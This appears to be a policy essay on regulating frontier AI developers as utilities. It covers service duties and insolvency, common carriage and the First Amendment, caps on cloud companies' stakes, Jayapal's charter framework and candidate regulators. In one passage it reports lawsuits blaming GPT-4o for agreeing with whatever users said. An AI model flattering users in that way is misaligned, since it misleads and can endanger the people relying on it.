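Keeping an old model running usually costs little. A copy that needs 64 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.1 million a year, and ten copies would cost about $11 million. Security is a bigger worry, because engineers have to keep patching the software around the old model.

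The duty to keep serving does the most harm when it keeps a bad model in service. Families who sued OpenAI over suicides blamed GPT-4o's tendency to agree with whatever users told it. A regulator that forced OpenAI to keep the model because people loved it would have preserved that tendency too. An operator should therefore be able to withdraw a model at once on grounds that meet the safety test, as long as it helps customers move to another. Drug companies can similarly recall a medicine before patients have found a replacement.

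### When the provider fails

A notice period cannot keep a service running if the company runs out of money. Ordinary bankruptcy law mainly protects creditors, who may get more by selling a developer's chips than by continuing its service to hospitals.

In the more common of Britain's two procedures for failed energy suppliers, the regulator appoints another company to take over the customers. It did this for 28 suppliers in the energy crisis that began in 2021, which cost households about £2.7 billion, or £94 each. This works because electricity is the same whoever sells it. But a hospital switched overnight to a different AI model for reading its records would have to test everything again.

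Special administration, the procedure for very large suppliers, would suit AI better. A court appoints an administrator whose first duty is to keep the service running at the lowest reasonable cost, and the government can lend the money to do so. Bulb, which supplied about 1.5 million homes, entered special administration in November 2021 and kept supplying them until Octopus Energy took over the business in December 2022. American law already has something similar for railway bankruptcies, in which the court must consider the public interest as well as those of creditors and shareholders.

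An administrator for an AI company would need the model's weights, the computing power and the engineers who run the model. The law could require each covered operator to keep a copy of the weights and the operating instructions with a trusted third party. It could also stop cloud suppliers from cutting off the service as long as the administrator paid the current bills. British insolvency law already limits how far IT suppliers can use a customer's insolvency to demand better terms.

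Somebody also has to cover the losses. Suppose Tally's hospitals pay $6 million a month and the system costs $7 million a month to run. Over the 18 months the hospitals need to replace it, the system would lose $18 million. If hospitals paying a third of the revenue left at once and costs stayed the same, the shortfall would rise to $3 million a month, or $54 million over the same period. The regulator could require Tally to hold a $54 million bond, and could test the arrangement once a year by having outsiders start the system from the stored copy.

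A bond is less realistic for the largest developers. No administrator could pay all of Anthropic's $895 billion in future commitments, so the administrator would have to be free to drop contracts for training new models and keep only those needed to serve existing customers. For a company like Osprey, the government would probably have to lend money until the business was sold, as the British government did for Bulb. Congress could recover the loan from the sale, and from a levy on the other developers if the sale raised too little.

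### Common carriers and free speech

A common carrier is a business legally required to serve the public without discrimination, such as a railway or a telephone company. The FCC cannot simply declare AI companies common carriers. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content", whereas an AI model is meant to return something different from what the user sent.

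American courts also ask whether a business offers to serve everyone alike. Several states have tried to treat Google's search engine and social media sites as common carriers, and Nie and colleagues report that these efforts met legal challenges because such services tailor their results to each user. Chatbots also tailor their answers. Nie and colleagues think that cloud computing fits the common carrier category better because it is uniform and easy to meter. They give two examples of why customers might want protection. Amazon dropped the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, saying that Parler could not effectively remove content inciting violence. Amazon and Google also stopped the messaging app Signal from using a technique that kept it available in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

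Congress could avoid the old definition by creating a new category for AI services, but the First Amendment would still apply. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not looked at everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not force the company to carry views it would leave out merely because the state wants a better balance of opinion.

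Courts have not settled how far this protects an AI company. A developer shapes its model's answers through training, much as an editor shapes a newspaper, and could argue that a law changing those answers changes its speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, doubted that the protection would be as strong if a company left the decisions to an AI system. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI, a chatbot company, as speech. The Pentagon litigation does not settle the question either, because Anthropic's free-speech claim there was that the government had punished it for its public criticism.

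A service duty is safest when it regulates access rather than content. A law requiring Kestrel to sell a hospital the same model it sells to other hospitals regulates a commercial transaction. In Turner Broadcasting v. FCC (1997), the Supreme Court even upheld a rule requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, because the government's purpose was to protect competition and free broadcasting rather than to favour any message. A law requiring Kestrel to retrain its model to give both sides of every political question would be much closer to the laws in Moody.

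The same line applies to the safety refusals that Kestrel has trained into its model. A duty to serve might entitle a weapons laboratory to buy the model, but not to demand a new version without the refusals. To compel Kestrel to build that version, Congress would need a separate power and a much stronger justification, and Kestrel would argue that the government was forcing its engineers to write something they did not believe.

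## Limiting mergers, ownership and lines of business

An equal-treatment duty forbids a cloud company from harming rival developers among its customers, while a structural limit removes its motive to harm them. For example, a structural limit could require Basalt, the invented cloud company, to sell its stake in Kestrel's rival.

American law has reserved six kinds of company decision for a regulator or a court.

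| Decision | Precedent | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Merger or change of control | Change in Bank Control Act (1978) | A buyer of 25 per cent of a bank's votes, and often of 10 per cent, gives 60 days' notice, and the regulator can refuse |
| Owning several layers | Bell System decree (1982) | AT&T gave up its local telephone companies under a judge's supervision |
| Shareholdings and contracts within a group | Public Utility Holding Company Act (1935) | Holding companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to approve their purchases of utility shares |
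| New lines of business | Bank Holding Company Act (1956) | The Federal Reserve decides which activities a bank's owner may enter |
| Major capital commitments | State certificates of need | A commission approves a power plant before construction starts |
| Directors and managers | Federal deposit insurance law | A troubled bank gives 30 days' notice of a new director, and the regulator can object |

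### Mergers and changes of control

The antitrust agencies can delay a large merger, but they have to persuade a court to block it. Many sector laws put the burden of proof on the companies instead. Two American power companies, for example, can merge only if the federal energy regulator finds the deal consistent with the public interest. The regulator has 180 days to decide and can extend that once by up to 180 more. The burden of proof matters a great deal for AI, because neither side can prove much about what the market will look like in two years.

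SpaceX absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. It later bought the coding tool Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, as DevOps.com reported. The xAI deal put rockets and satellites under the same owner as data centres, models and the social network X. The Cursor deal is more worrying for competition. Cursor had let programmers choose among several developers' models, including Claude, and SpaceX now has a reason to steer them towards Grok. A regulator could have approved the purchase on condition that the tool kept offering competing models on equal terms for five years.

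Companies can also get most of the benefits of a merger without buying shares. In July 2025, after OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. A merger rule for AI should therefore cover any deal in which a company licenses a developer's main technology and hires much of its technical staff.

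Control of Anthropic could change without any deal. Its seven co-founders control it through a single special share, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Shortly before the listing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) put the projected voting power of the founders' company at 50.1 per cent. Mowshowitz expects the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. A statute should therefore define control as the power to choose most of the board, however a person acquires it.

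### Stakes in developers

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company, worth about $161 billion, and Google held 13.4 per cent, worth about $147 billion. These shares carry no votes. Both investors also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell models that compete with Claude. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

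The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's products. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies can see its prices there, and that they may give scarce computing power to "competitors in which they have invested". Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

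Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 27 per cent in October 2025, though later fundraising has probably diluted it. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of the total. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops Gemini, which it builds into its search engine and phones. In 2015 it bought a stake in SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

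The usual tests for control miss most of this. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control, and closed that case too. The Federal Reserve's rules generally presume that an investor with no votes controls a bank only once it has a third of the equity. Amazon would have 23.6 per cent of Anthropic if it converted all its notes into shares, but a cap in the notes' terms currently prevents this.

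In an older case, the US Supreme Court took a stricter view of non-voting stakes. The chemical company du Pont owned 23 per cent of General Motors and sold it paint and fabric. In 1957 the Court held that the shareholding violated antitrust law because it had helped du Pont win General Motors' business. A lower court then let du Pont keep its shares but give up the votes. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough and ordered a full sale. Anthropic's position is less like General Motors' because it buys from several cloud providers, but the case is still a good argument that taking away an investor's votes does not remove the problem.

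Whether a cloud company gains from hurting a customer depends on the size of its stake in the customer's rival. Suppose Basalt owns 30 per cent of Kestrel's rival and makes Kestrel wait for chips, and Kestrel loses $1 billion in sales. Kestrel would have spent 30 per cent of that on Basalt's cloud, where Basalt's margin is 40 per cent, so Basalt loses $120 million in profit. If 40 per cent of the lost sales go to the rival, which has a 50 per cent margin, the rival makes $200 million more profit. Basalt's share of that is $60 million, and it earns another $48 million by renting the rival more computing power. Basalt therefore gains $108 million in total, $12 million less than it loses.

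If the rival picked up 50 per cent of the lost sales instead of 40 per cent, Basalt would gain $135 million and come out ahead. If Basalt owned the whole rival, it would gain $248 million even at 40 per cent. With a 10 per cent stake, it would lose money at either percentage. This is an argument for capping stakes at about 10 per cent instead of banning them.

A stake in the customer itself, by contrast, gives the customer some protection. Amazon would lose money on its Anthropic shares if it denied Anthropic chips. The companies at risk are the start-ups in which no cloud company has invested. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals when she ran the Federal Trade Commission, said in November that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

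A cap on shares alone would leave other ways to influence a developer. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. The Broadcom notes cover Anthropic's chip rent, and their 9 per cent interest compounds. The rule should count convertible notes as shares and require developers to report large loans from their suppliers.

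### OpenAI's board

The attorneys general of Delaware and California set the most detailed conditions that any American official has placed on an AI company's governance. The company was OpenAI, which began as a charity and in October 2025 turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Because the two attorneys general oversee charitable assets, OpenAI needed them not to object to the change.

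The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares, but it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's rules would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may observe meetings of the company's board but not sit on it. OpenAI also agreed to give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes, and told California it would stay in the state.

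These conditions give some people at OpenAI a clear legal right to say no. But when the restructuring closed, everyone on the company's board also sat on the foundation's board, and Kolter was the only foundation director who was not on the company's board. Delaware required at least two such directors within a year. A committee that depends on colleagues for its budget and information may find it hard to stop a launch worth billions. The attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI had been a charity, so they could not have imposed the same terms on Google or SpaceX.

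A licensing statute could impose them on every covered developer. It could also extend the Clayton Act's ban on one person sitting on the boards of two competitors. The extended ban would prevent a cloud company from appointing a director or observer at a developer whose models compete with its own. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024, while antitrust agencies were examining the relationship.

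### New businesses and large commitments

A company that owns a bank may generally enter only businesses that Congress or the Federal Reserve has accepted as financial. Since 1999, well-run groups have been able to start most of these businesses and notify the Federal Reserve up to 30 days afterward. The Bell decree was stricter. It barred the new regional telephone companies from long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and information services unless the court granted a waiver, which by the early 1990s commonly took years.

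AI companies launch products too often for a regulator to approve each one in advance. If a company adds a spreadsheet tool, notifying the regulator afterwards is enough. Prior approval makes sense when a company enters another layer of the industry, for example when a cloud company starts selling its own frontier model, because it then competes with customers who depend on its services.

The case for advance approval is even weaker for large capital commitments. State commissions approve power plants in advance because captive customers will pay for them for decades. Anthropic's customers can leave, and a regulator has no better idea than Anthropic how much computing power the company will need in 2030. Even a short review would hurt a developer that orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. There are two exceptions. If the regulator caps a developer's prices, it has to decide which investments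 customers must pay for. If a supplier is also a large shareholder in the developer, the regulator should be able to check that their contract is on market terms, as bank regulators do under a similar rule for a bank's dealings with its affiliates.

### The case for separating cloud from models

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the problem begins in the concentrated lower layers, chips and cloud computing. When the companies that dominate them also develop models or applications, they can favour their own products or require customers to buy one product to get another. Narechania and Sitaraman expect this to result in fewer independent companies in the upper layers and less innovation. Open-weight models do not solve this, because whoever runs them needs the same chips and data centres.

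In the article, Narechania and Sitaraman list structural separation first among the tools from utility law, followed by interoperability rules, equal treatment and price controls. They also want public computing facilities, and they leave open whether a statute, an agency or the courts should set the rules. They answer the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate by arguing that the layers hardly change, even though the products change quickly.

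Events since 2024 have mostly supported that reply. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still lead the cloud market, and Anthropic's prospectus now lists most of the dangers the article describes. The prediction about independent developers has been less accurate so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed at the frontier while renting computing power from companies with models of their own. A supporter of separation could reply that both gave their cloud providers large stakes, and that a start-up today might get worse terms.

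### The National AI Charter Act framework

Jayapal's proposal, which she released on 1 October 2026, is a framework for a future law and has not been introduced as a bill. It goes well beyond separating cloud from models. The announcement, Swenson's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), states that any AI company that refused a charter or broke its terms would have to shut down.

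According to Broadband Breakfast, Congress would approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees and advised by a bipartisan council of state attorneys general, would approve the charters of smaller companies and supervise all chartered companies. Each charter would need reapproval every ten years.

The structural terms are these:

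- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.
- A chartered company could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals.
- Interlocking boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals would be illegal.
- The board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to it.
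- Companies that used their dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users could face separation orders.

Other terms concern conduct. High-risk systems would need federal approval after tests in isolated government facilities, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and companies would have to bargain with unions. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal adds a ban on using AI surveillance to set prices, criminal liability for reckless or repeated offences, and a "Monopoly Data Tax" to fund direct payments to all Americans. The charter would not override existing federal, state or local laws.

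Jayapal argues that all of this belongs in one law because the harms have a common cause. If companies make money by tracking people and dominating markets, separate bills on privacy, children's safety and competition leave that cause in place, and lobbyists can defeat them one at a time. That may be right about the politics, but under a single law a company could lose its right to operate over a labour dispute unrelated to the safety of its models.

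Saxena reports that Jayapal, when asked on 1 December, said Amazon Web Services would have to give up either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. The ban on retail would also separate Amazon's models from its shops. Google could not keep both Gemini and its search engine, and SpaceX could not keep both Grok and X. Even Anthropic would have to choose between developing Claude and owning the data centres it plans to build, if those count as infrastructure.

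It is unclear whether they count. Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions apply to particular corporate structures. A drafter would have to decide whether a developer may own data centres for its own use, whether the ban on cross-shareholdings covers non-voting shares, and how long companies have to sell.

Loose wording has undone earlier laws separating lines of business. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, mainly to get railways out of coal mining. In 1909 the Supreme Court read the law as allowing a railway to carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, so railways could keep their mines in subsidiaries. Glass-Steagall prohibited banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in underwriting securities. In 1987 the Federal Reserve let a bank affiliate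 earn up to 5 per cent of its revenue from such work, and by 1996 it had raised the limit to 25 per cent.

The role of Congress is the framework's oddest feature, because an official, not Congress, charters the national banks on which the framework is modeled. Congress did charter the Second Bank of the United States directly, for 20 years, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832 after a fight over the bank's political power, and the charter lapsed in 1836. If 200 AI companies were worth more than $1 billion, Congress would have to pass about 20 renewals a year, each of which a president could veto. Companies would have a strong incentive to spend heavily on lobbying, contrary to Jayapal's aims. Letting the new authority approve all charters under published criteria would avoid these problems.

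### What separation would cost

Google designs its chips, data centres and models together, and a separated Gemini would lose some of that coordination. It would also have to pay a cloud company's profit margin on every request it served. However, contracts can evidently replace much of what common ownership provides, since Anthropic has developed leading models on chips it rents from Google and Amazon.

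A better objection is that ownership limits would deprive AI companies of funding. Before Anthropic's listing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in it and Google about $23 billion. Together that was about 29 per cent of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had raised. In November 2024, as part of the search monopoly case, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to compete, and in March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

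Anthropic now needs less investment from cloud companies. Its listing raised $81.3 billion from the public, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, of which Google supplied about $10 billion. But a newcomer cannot sell shares to the public on that scale. If cloud companies are banned from investing in developers, a new developer may never get enough chips to start, and the ban would protect the two existing independent developers from competition. A 10 per cent cap would keep some of this funding available.

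The benefit of separation depends on how badly the cloud companies treat their rivals today. The Federal Trade Commission found some favouritism in the supply of chips, but the cloud companies also earn large fees by selling Claude, which gives them a strong reason to keep it available. Data on the waiting times and prices that comparable developers face would show whether the incentive to favour some developers outweighs the incentive to sell Claude. A regulator enforcing an equal-treatment rule would already be collecting this data.

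### Evidence from Bell and BT

Until 1984, AT&T owned most of America's local telephone networks, the main long-distance network and the factory that made much of the equipment. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, accusing it of shutting out competitors. AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up its local companies two years later, which became seven regional ones.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, 2022) compares US patenting in telecommunications with patenting in other technologies, before and after the breakup. Telecommunications patents rose by 19 per cent relative to the others. The increase came from companies unconnected with Bell, whose inventions were more varied. Bell's successors patented less than before, but they produced no fewer of the most important inventions.

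Patents are an imperfect measure, partly because they do not capture the basic science that made Bell's laboratories famous. Regulators had also begun opening the equipment market in the 1970s, so the split may not explain the whole result. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), an earlier study by the same two economists and two colleagues, makes the result more convincing. It examines the 1956 settlement of another case, in which AT&T licensed its existing patents free of charge but kept its networks and factory together. Innovation by others increased outside telecommunications, but free access to the technology made no measurable difference within the industry, where Bell still controlled the main customers for equipment.

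For AI, this suggests that open access to models or chips will not help competitors much if the companies that control the route to customers shut them out. But the cloud companies resell their rivals' models, whereas Bell bought most of its equipment from itself, so separating the cloud business from the model business would probably raise innovation by less than the Bell split did.

Britain tried a milder remedy in 2005, when BT, which owned nearly all the country's local telephone lines, promised to put them into a separate division called Openreach. Openreach would serve rival broadband companies on the same terms as BT's own broadband business. Rivals used about 200,000 of these lines at the start of 2006 and more than 5 million by the end of 2008. The regulator had also cut the price of the lines, which must explain part of the rise. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and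 Verboven, 2015) found that rivals' entry did little to increase the number of people with broadband once the market had matured, but did bring faster connections.

Making Openreach a separate division of BT did not end favouritism. In 2017 the regulator, Ofcom, fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced compensation to other companies for late installations. Ofcom was also concerned that BT made Openreach's investment decisions with its own retail business in mind. That year BT agreed to turn Openreach into a separate company with its own staff and a mostly independent board, though BT still owns it and sets its overall budget.

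Full-fibre lines reached about 3 per cent of British homes and businesses in 2017 and about 78 per cent in 2025. Legal separation may have helped, but rival companies were also laying fibre, and Ofcom had given them access to BT's ducts and poles.

### Divestiture, subsidiaries or conduct rules

| Form | What the company may own | What the regulator has to do afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
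| Full divestiture | One layer | Watch for new stakes and exclusive deals | Loses coordination and funding, and is hard to reverse |
| Separate subsidiary | Both layers, with separate boards, staff and accounts | Audit dealings between them | The parent still profits from favouritism |
| Conduct rules | Both layers | Compare the treatment of every customer | Depends on catching each violation |

Divestiture needs the least supervision once it is complete, but completing it can take 20 years. The 1935 holding company law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to reduce each utility group to a single connected system. Companies proposed their own plans, and the commission could impose one if they didn't. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. The AI industry would be very different by the end of a breakup that long.

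The evidence so far does not justify splitting every cloud company from its models. It does support a cap on stakes, and a requirement that cloud companies put their own models in subsidiaries that buy computing power on published terms. A regulator that found repeated favouritism could then order a sale, much as Jayapal's separation orders would allow, and the subsidiary would already have the accounts and staff to survive alone. The cap might read:

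> A company that supplies more than 10 per cent of the computing power sold to AI developers may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes or equity of a covered developer that it does not wholly own. Convertible notes count as shares. Current holders have five years to comply.

Under the exception for wholly owned developers, the subsidiary rule covers Gemini. At the listing price, Amazon would have to sell about $51 billion of Anthropic shares and Google about $37 billion, not counting Amazon's notes. The total is slightly more than the listing raised, so a rushed sale could lower the share price and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. The Supreme Court gave du Pont up to ten years to sell its General Motors shares, and Congress eased the tax on the sale.

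## Choosing the regulator

To enforce a cap on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, a regulator needs market analysts. To license Kestrel, it needs engineers who can try to break a model. It also needs accountants for price caps and, for service duties, people to handle complaints from customers such as Tally's hospitals. No American agency has enough of all four, so Congress would have to enlarge an existing agency, create a new one or divide the work.

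### The Commerce Department's testing centre

CAISI is the natural candidate for licensing, because it already tests frontier models and several bills would give it more power. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still common. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* ranks the agency's engineers among the best in Washington. But NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, says developers take part in the tests voluntarily, and nobody has to act on the results.

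Its budget is small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million over two years, which makes about $15 million a year. IFP, a think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

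IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year for the tasks in the administration's 2025 AI plan, which do not include licensing. If five developers each release three models a year, and each review takes 100 experts 90 days, the regulator needs about 370 experts, who would cost roughly $130 million a year, excluding computing costs. A levy could easily raise this amount, which is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter.

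The sums under discussion in Washington so far are much smaller. The president's proposed budget includes $27 million for 2027. A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

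CAISI also has little independence. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In October officials planned to have three senior CAISI staff report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

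Being closer to the White House might bring the centre more money and influence. Transformer reports that the centre's tests had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June. But a company that lost its licence would struggle to tell whether the reason was a test result or a political grudge, especially if the tests stayed secret.

Transformer also reports that some legislators have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. Nuclear power offers a precedent. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

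### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has 1,100 staff and a budget of $383.6 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*. Its lawyers and economists already investigate mergers, which is much of the work that structural limits require. The agency also collects millions of consumer complaints a year.

The FTC can act on AI without a new statute. It can sue over unfair methods of competition and over unfair or deceptive practices, and it can order companies to answer questions for a study. If a developer promised business customers 60 days' notice before retiring a model and gave them five, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. It could say the same of a false public claim to have hired a safety auditor. But it cannot require a licence or cap a price, and it can seldom make a company serve someone.

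If Congress made AI services common carriers under the Communications Act, the FTC could lose authority over them, because the FTC Act exempts such carriers. To prevent this, a drafter would need to change that exemption.

The FTC is slow when it has to go to court. It sued Meta over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp in December 2020 and lost at trial in November 2025. The agency also had only two commissioners in April 2026, although the law provides for five.

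The FTC's history is a reason not to simply add AI to its duties. In 1991 Congress told the agency to oversee banks and credit unions that lacked federal deposit insurance. The agency lacked the money and expertise for the job, and since 1992 Congress has barred it from spending on some or all of that work, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

### A new agency, and who can fire its head

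Ramzanali and Lenhart argued in December 2026 for a new expert agency. They write that the government has built up "regulatory debt" by relying on laws written for other purposes and industries, and one of their examples is the use of export law against Anthropic. They compare this to "technical debt" in software, which builds up when programmers patch old code so often that it becomes hard to change.

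The proposed agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection, and prepare for future technologies. Its proponents argue that rules for a few frontier developers will not be enough, because AI depends on cloud computing, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. This is a good argument for having engineers and market analysts work in the same agency. The broader mandate would also make the agency much bigger and give more companies a reason to fight the bill. Congress could begin with frontier developers and cloud companies and add search engines and app stores later.

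Until June 2026, Congress could have created a new agency whose leaders the president could not easily fire. It had allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this limit is unconstitutional because the FTC exercises executive power when it writes rules, imposes penalties and sues.

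DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the president may now remove the heads of most independent agencies at will. The dissenters listed the nuclear and energy regulators among those affected. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, five justices treated the Federal Reserve as an exception because of its history and role. Courts would almost certainly treat an AI regulator that issued licences and fines like the FTC.

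The Court left some room for a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". Congress might put testing in a separate institute that only measures models and publishes results, and protect its director from dismissal. An official the president can remove would decide whether to license a model. A president could still have a dangerous model approved, but the public would know what the tests had found. Courts have not ruled on such a design.

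### The states

The president cannot fire state officials. State utility commissions also have more experience than any federal agency in setting retail prices and handling customers' complaints. Their staffs range from fewer than fifty people in some small states to well over a thousand in California. Voters elect the commissioners in about ten states, and governors appoint most of the rest.

The commissions' statutes list the industries they cover, such as electricity, gas and water, so a legislature would have to add AI. Even then, a state would struggle to cap prices. In Smith v. Illinois Bell (1930), the Supreme Court held that a state setting local telephone rates had to separate the cost of local service from the cost of interstate service. Kestrel serves the whole country with one model, so Ohio's commission would have to decide how much of the cost of a training run to assign to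 Ohio. If the other 49 states used different formulas, Kestrel might recover its costs twice over or only half of them.

States have made more progress on safety. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will soon require independent auditors, and California will start designating and overseeing auditing organisations.

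Congress can override state AI laws but has not yet done so. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal them. Unless Congress acts, challengers would usually have to show that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or burdens interstate commerce too heavily. In National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A state can therefore probably set safety conditions for models sold to its residents, but its case would be weaker if it tried to control how a company in another state trains them.

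The Institute for Security and Technology warns about the timing of a federal override of state laws. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law would replace state safety laws and have CAISI develop the tests later. Developers might then face no working state or federal rules for several years. A statute could avoid this gap by ending state authority over each subject only when the federal rule on that subject comes into force.

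### Private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private regulators that the government would authorise and oversee. A developer could choose to join one and, if certified as meeting a heightened standard of care, would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several private ones could try different methods and compete on cost and quality. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

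Speed is the best argument for this plan. A private body can hire engineers at market salaries and change its tests in a week. But joining is voluntary, so developers will join only if the benefit exceeds the cost. A developer with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $10 billion misuse case would save $100 million a year on average by joining, and would refuse to join a scheme that cost more than that. A developer that thought courts would never hold it responsible for misuse would expect to gain nothing. The plan also offers no way to cap prices, compel service or limit ownership.

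Competition among regulators can also go badly wrong. Before 2008, American mortgage lenders could choose between federal regulators funded by fees from the firms they supervised. Countrywide, the largest lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, another lender, paid at least 12 per cent of that office's fees and collapsed in 2008. Congress abolished the office two years later. With only about five frontier developers, a private AI regulator would depend even more on each customer. Ball's proposal includes safeguards to stop regulators from competing by lowering their standards, but the government would have to retest some certified models to know whether those safeguards worked.

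In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single private regulator for AI based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator with the power to shut out a developer would probably need similar supervision.

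| Candidate | Powers now | Staff and budget | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests by agreement | Less than a third of its British counterpart's staff; about $15 million | Weak | Quick tests, but no power to decide |
| FTC | Lawsuits, studies and merger challenges | 1,100; $383.6 million | President can remove commissioners | Years for a large case |
| New agency | None | None yet | President could probably remove its head | Years to set up |
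| State commissions | Utilities named in state law | From dozens of staff to over a thousand | Free of the president, not of state politics | Most of a year for a rate case |
| Private regulators | Only what developers agree to | Fees from developers | Depends on who pays and supervises | Probably the fastest |

CAISI's engineers are the best starting point for licences, and the FTC's economists for structural limits. Under a federal standard, state commissions could handle complaints about local services such as Tally's. None of the five is ready to cap a national developer's prices.

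### The capture argument

Any of these regulators might end up serving the interests of the companies it oversees. In the classic account of this problem, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry", not imposed to protect the public as many economists had assumed. Companies seek regulation because a government can do things they cannot do alone, such as pay subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes and stop price-cutting. In return, they provide votes and campaign money.

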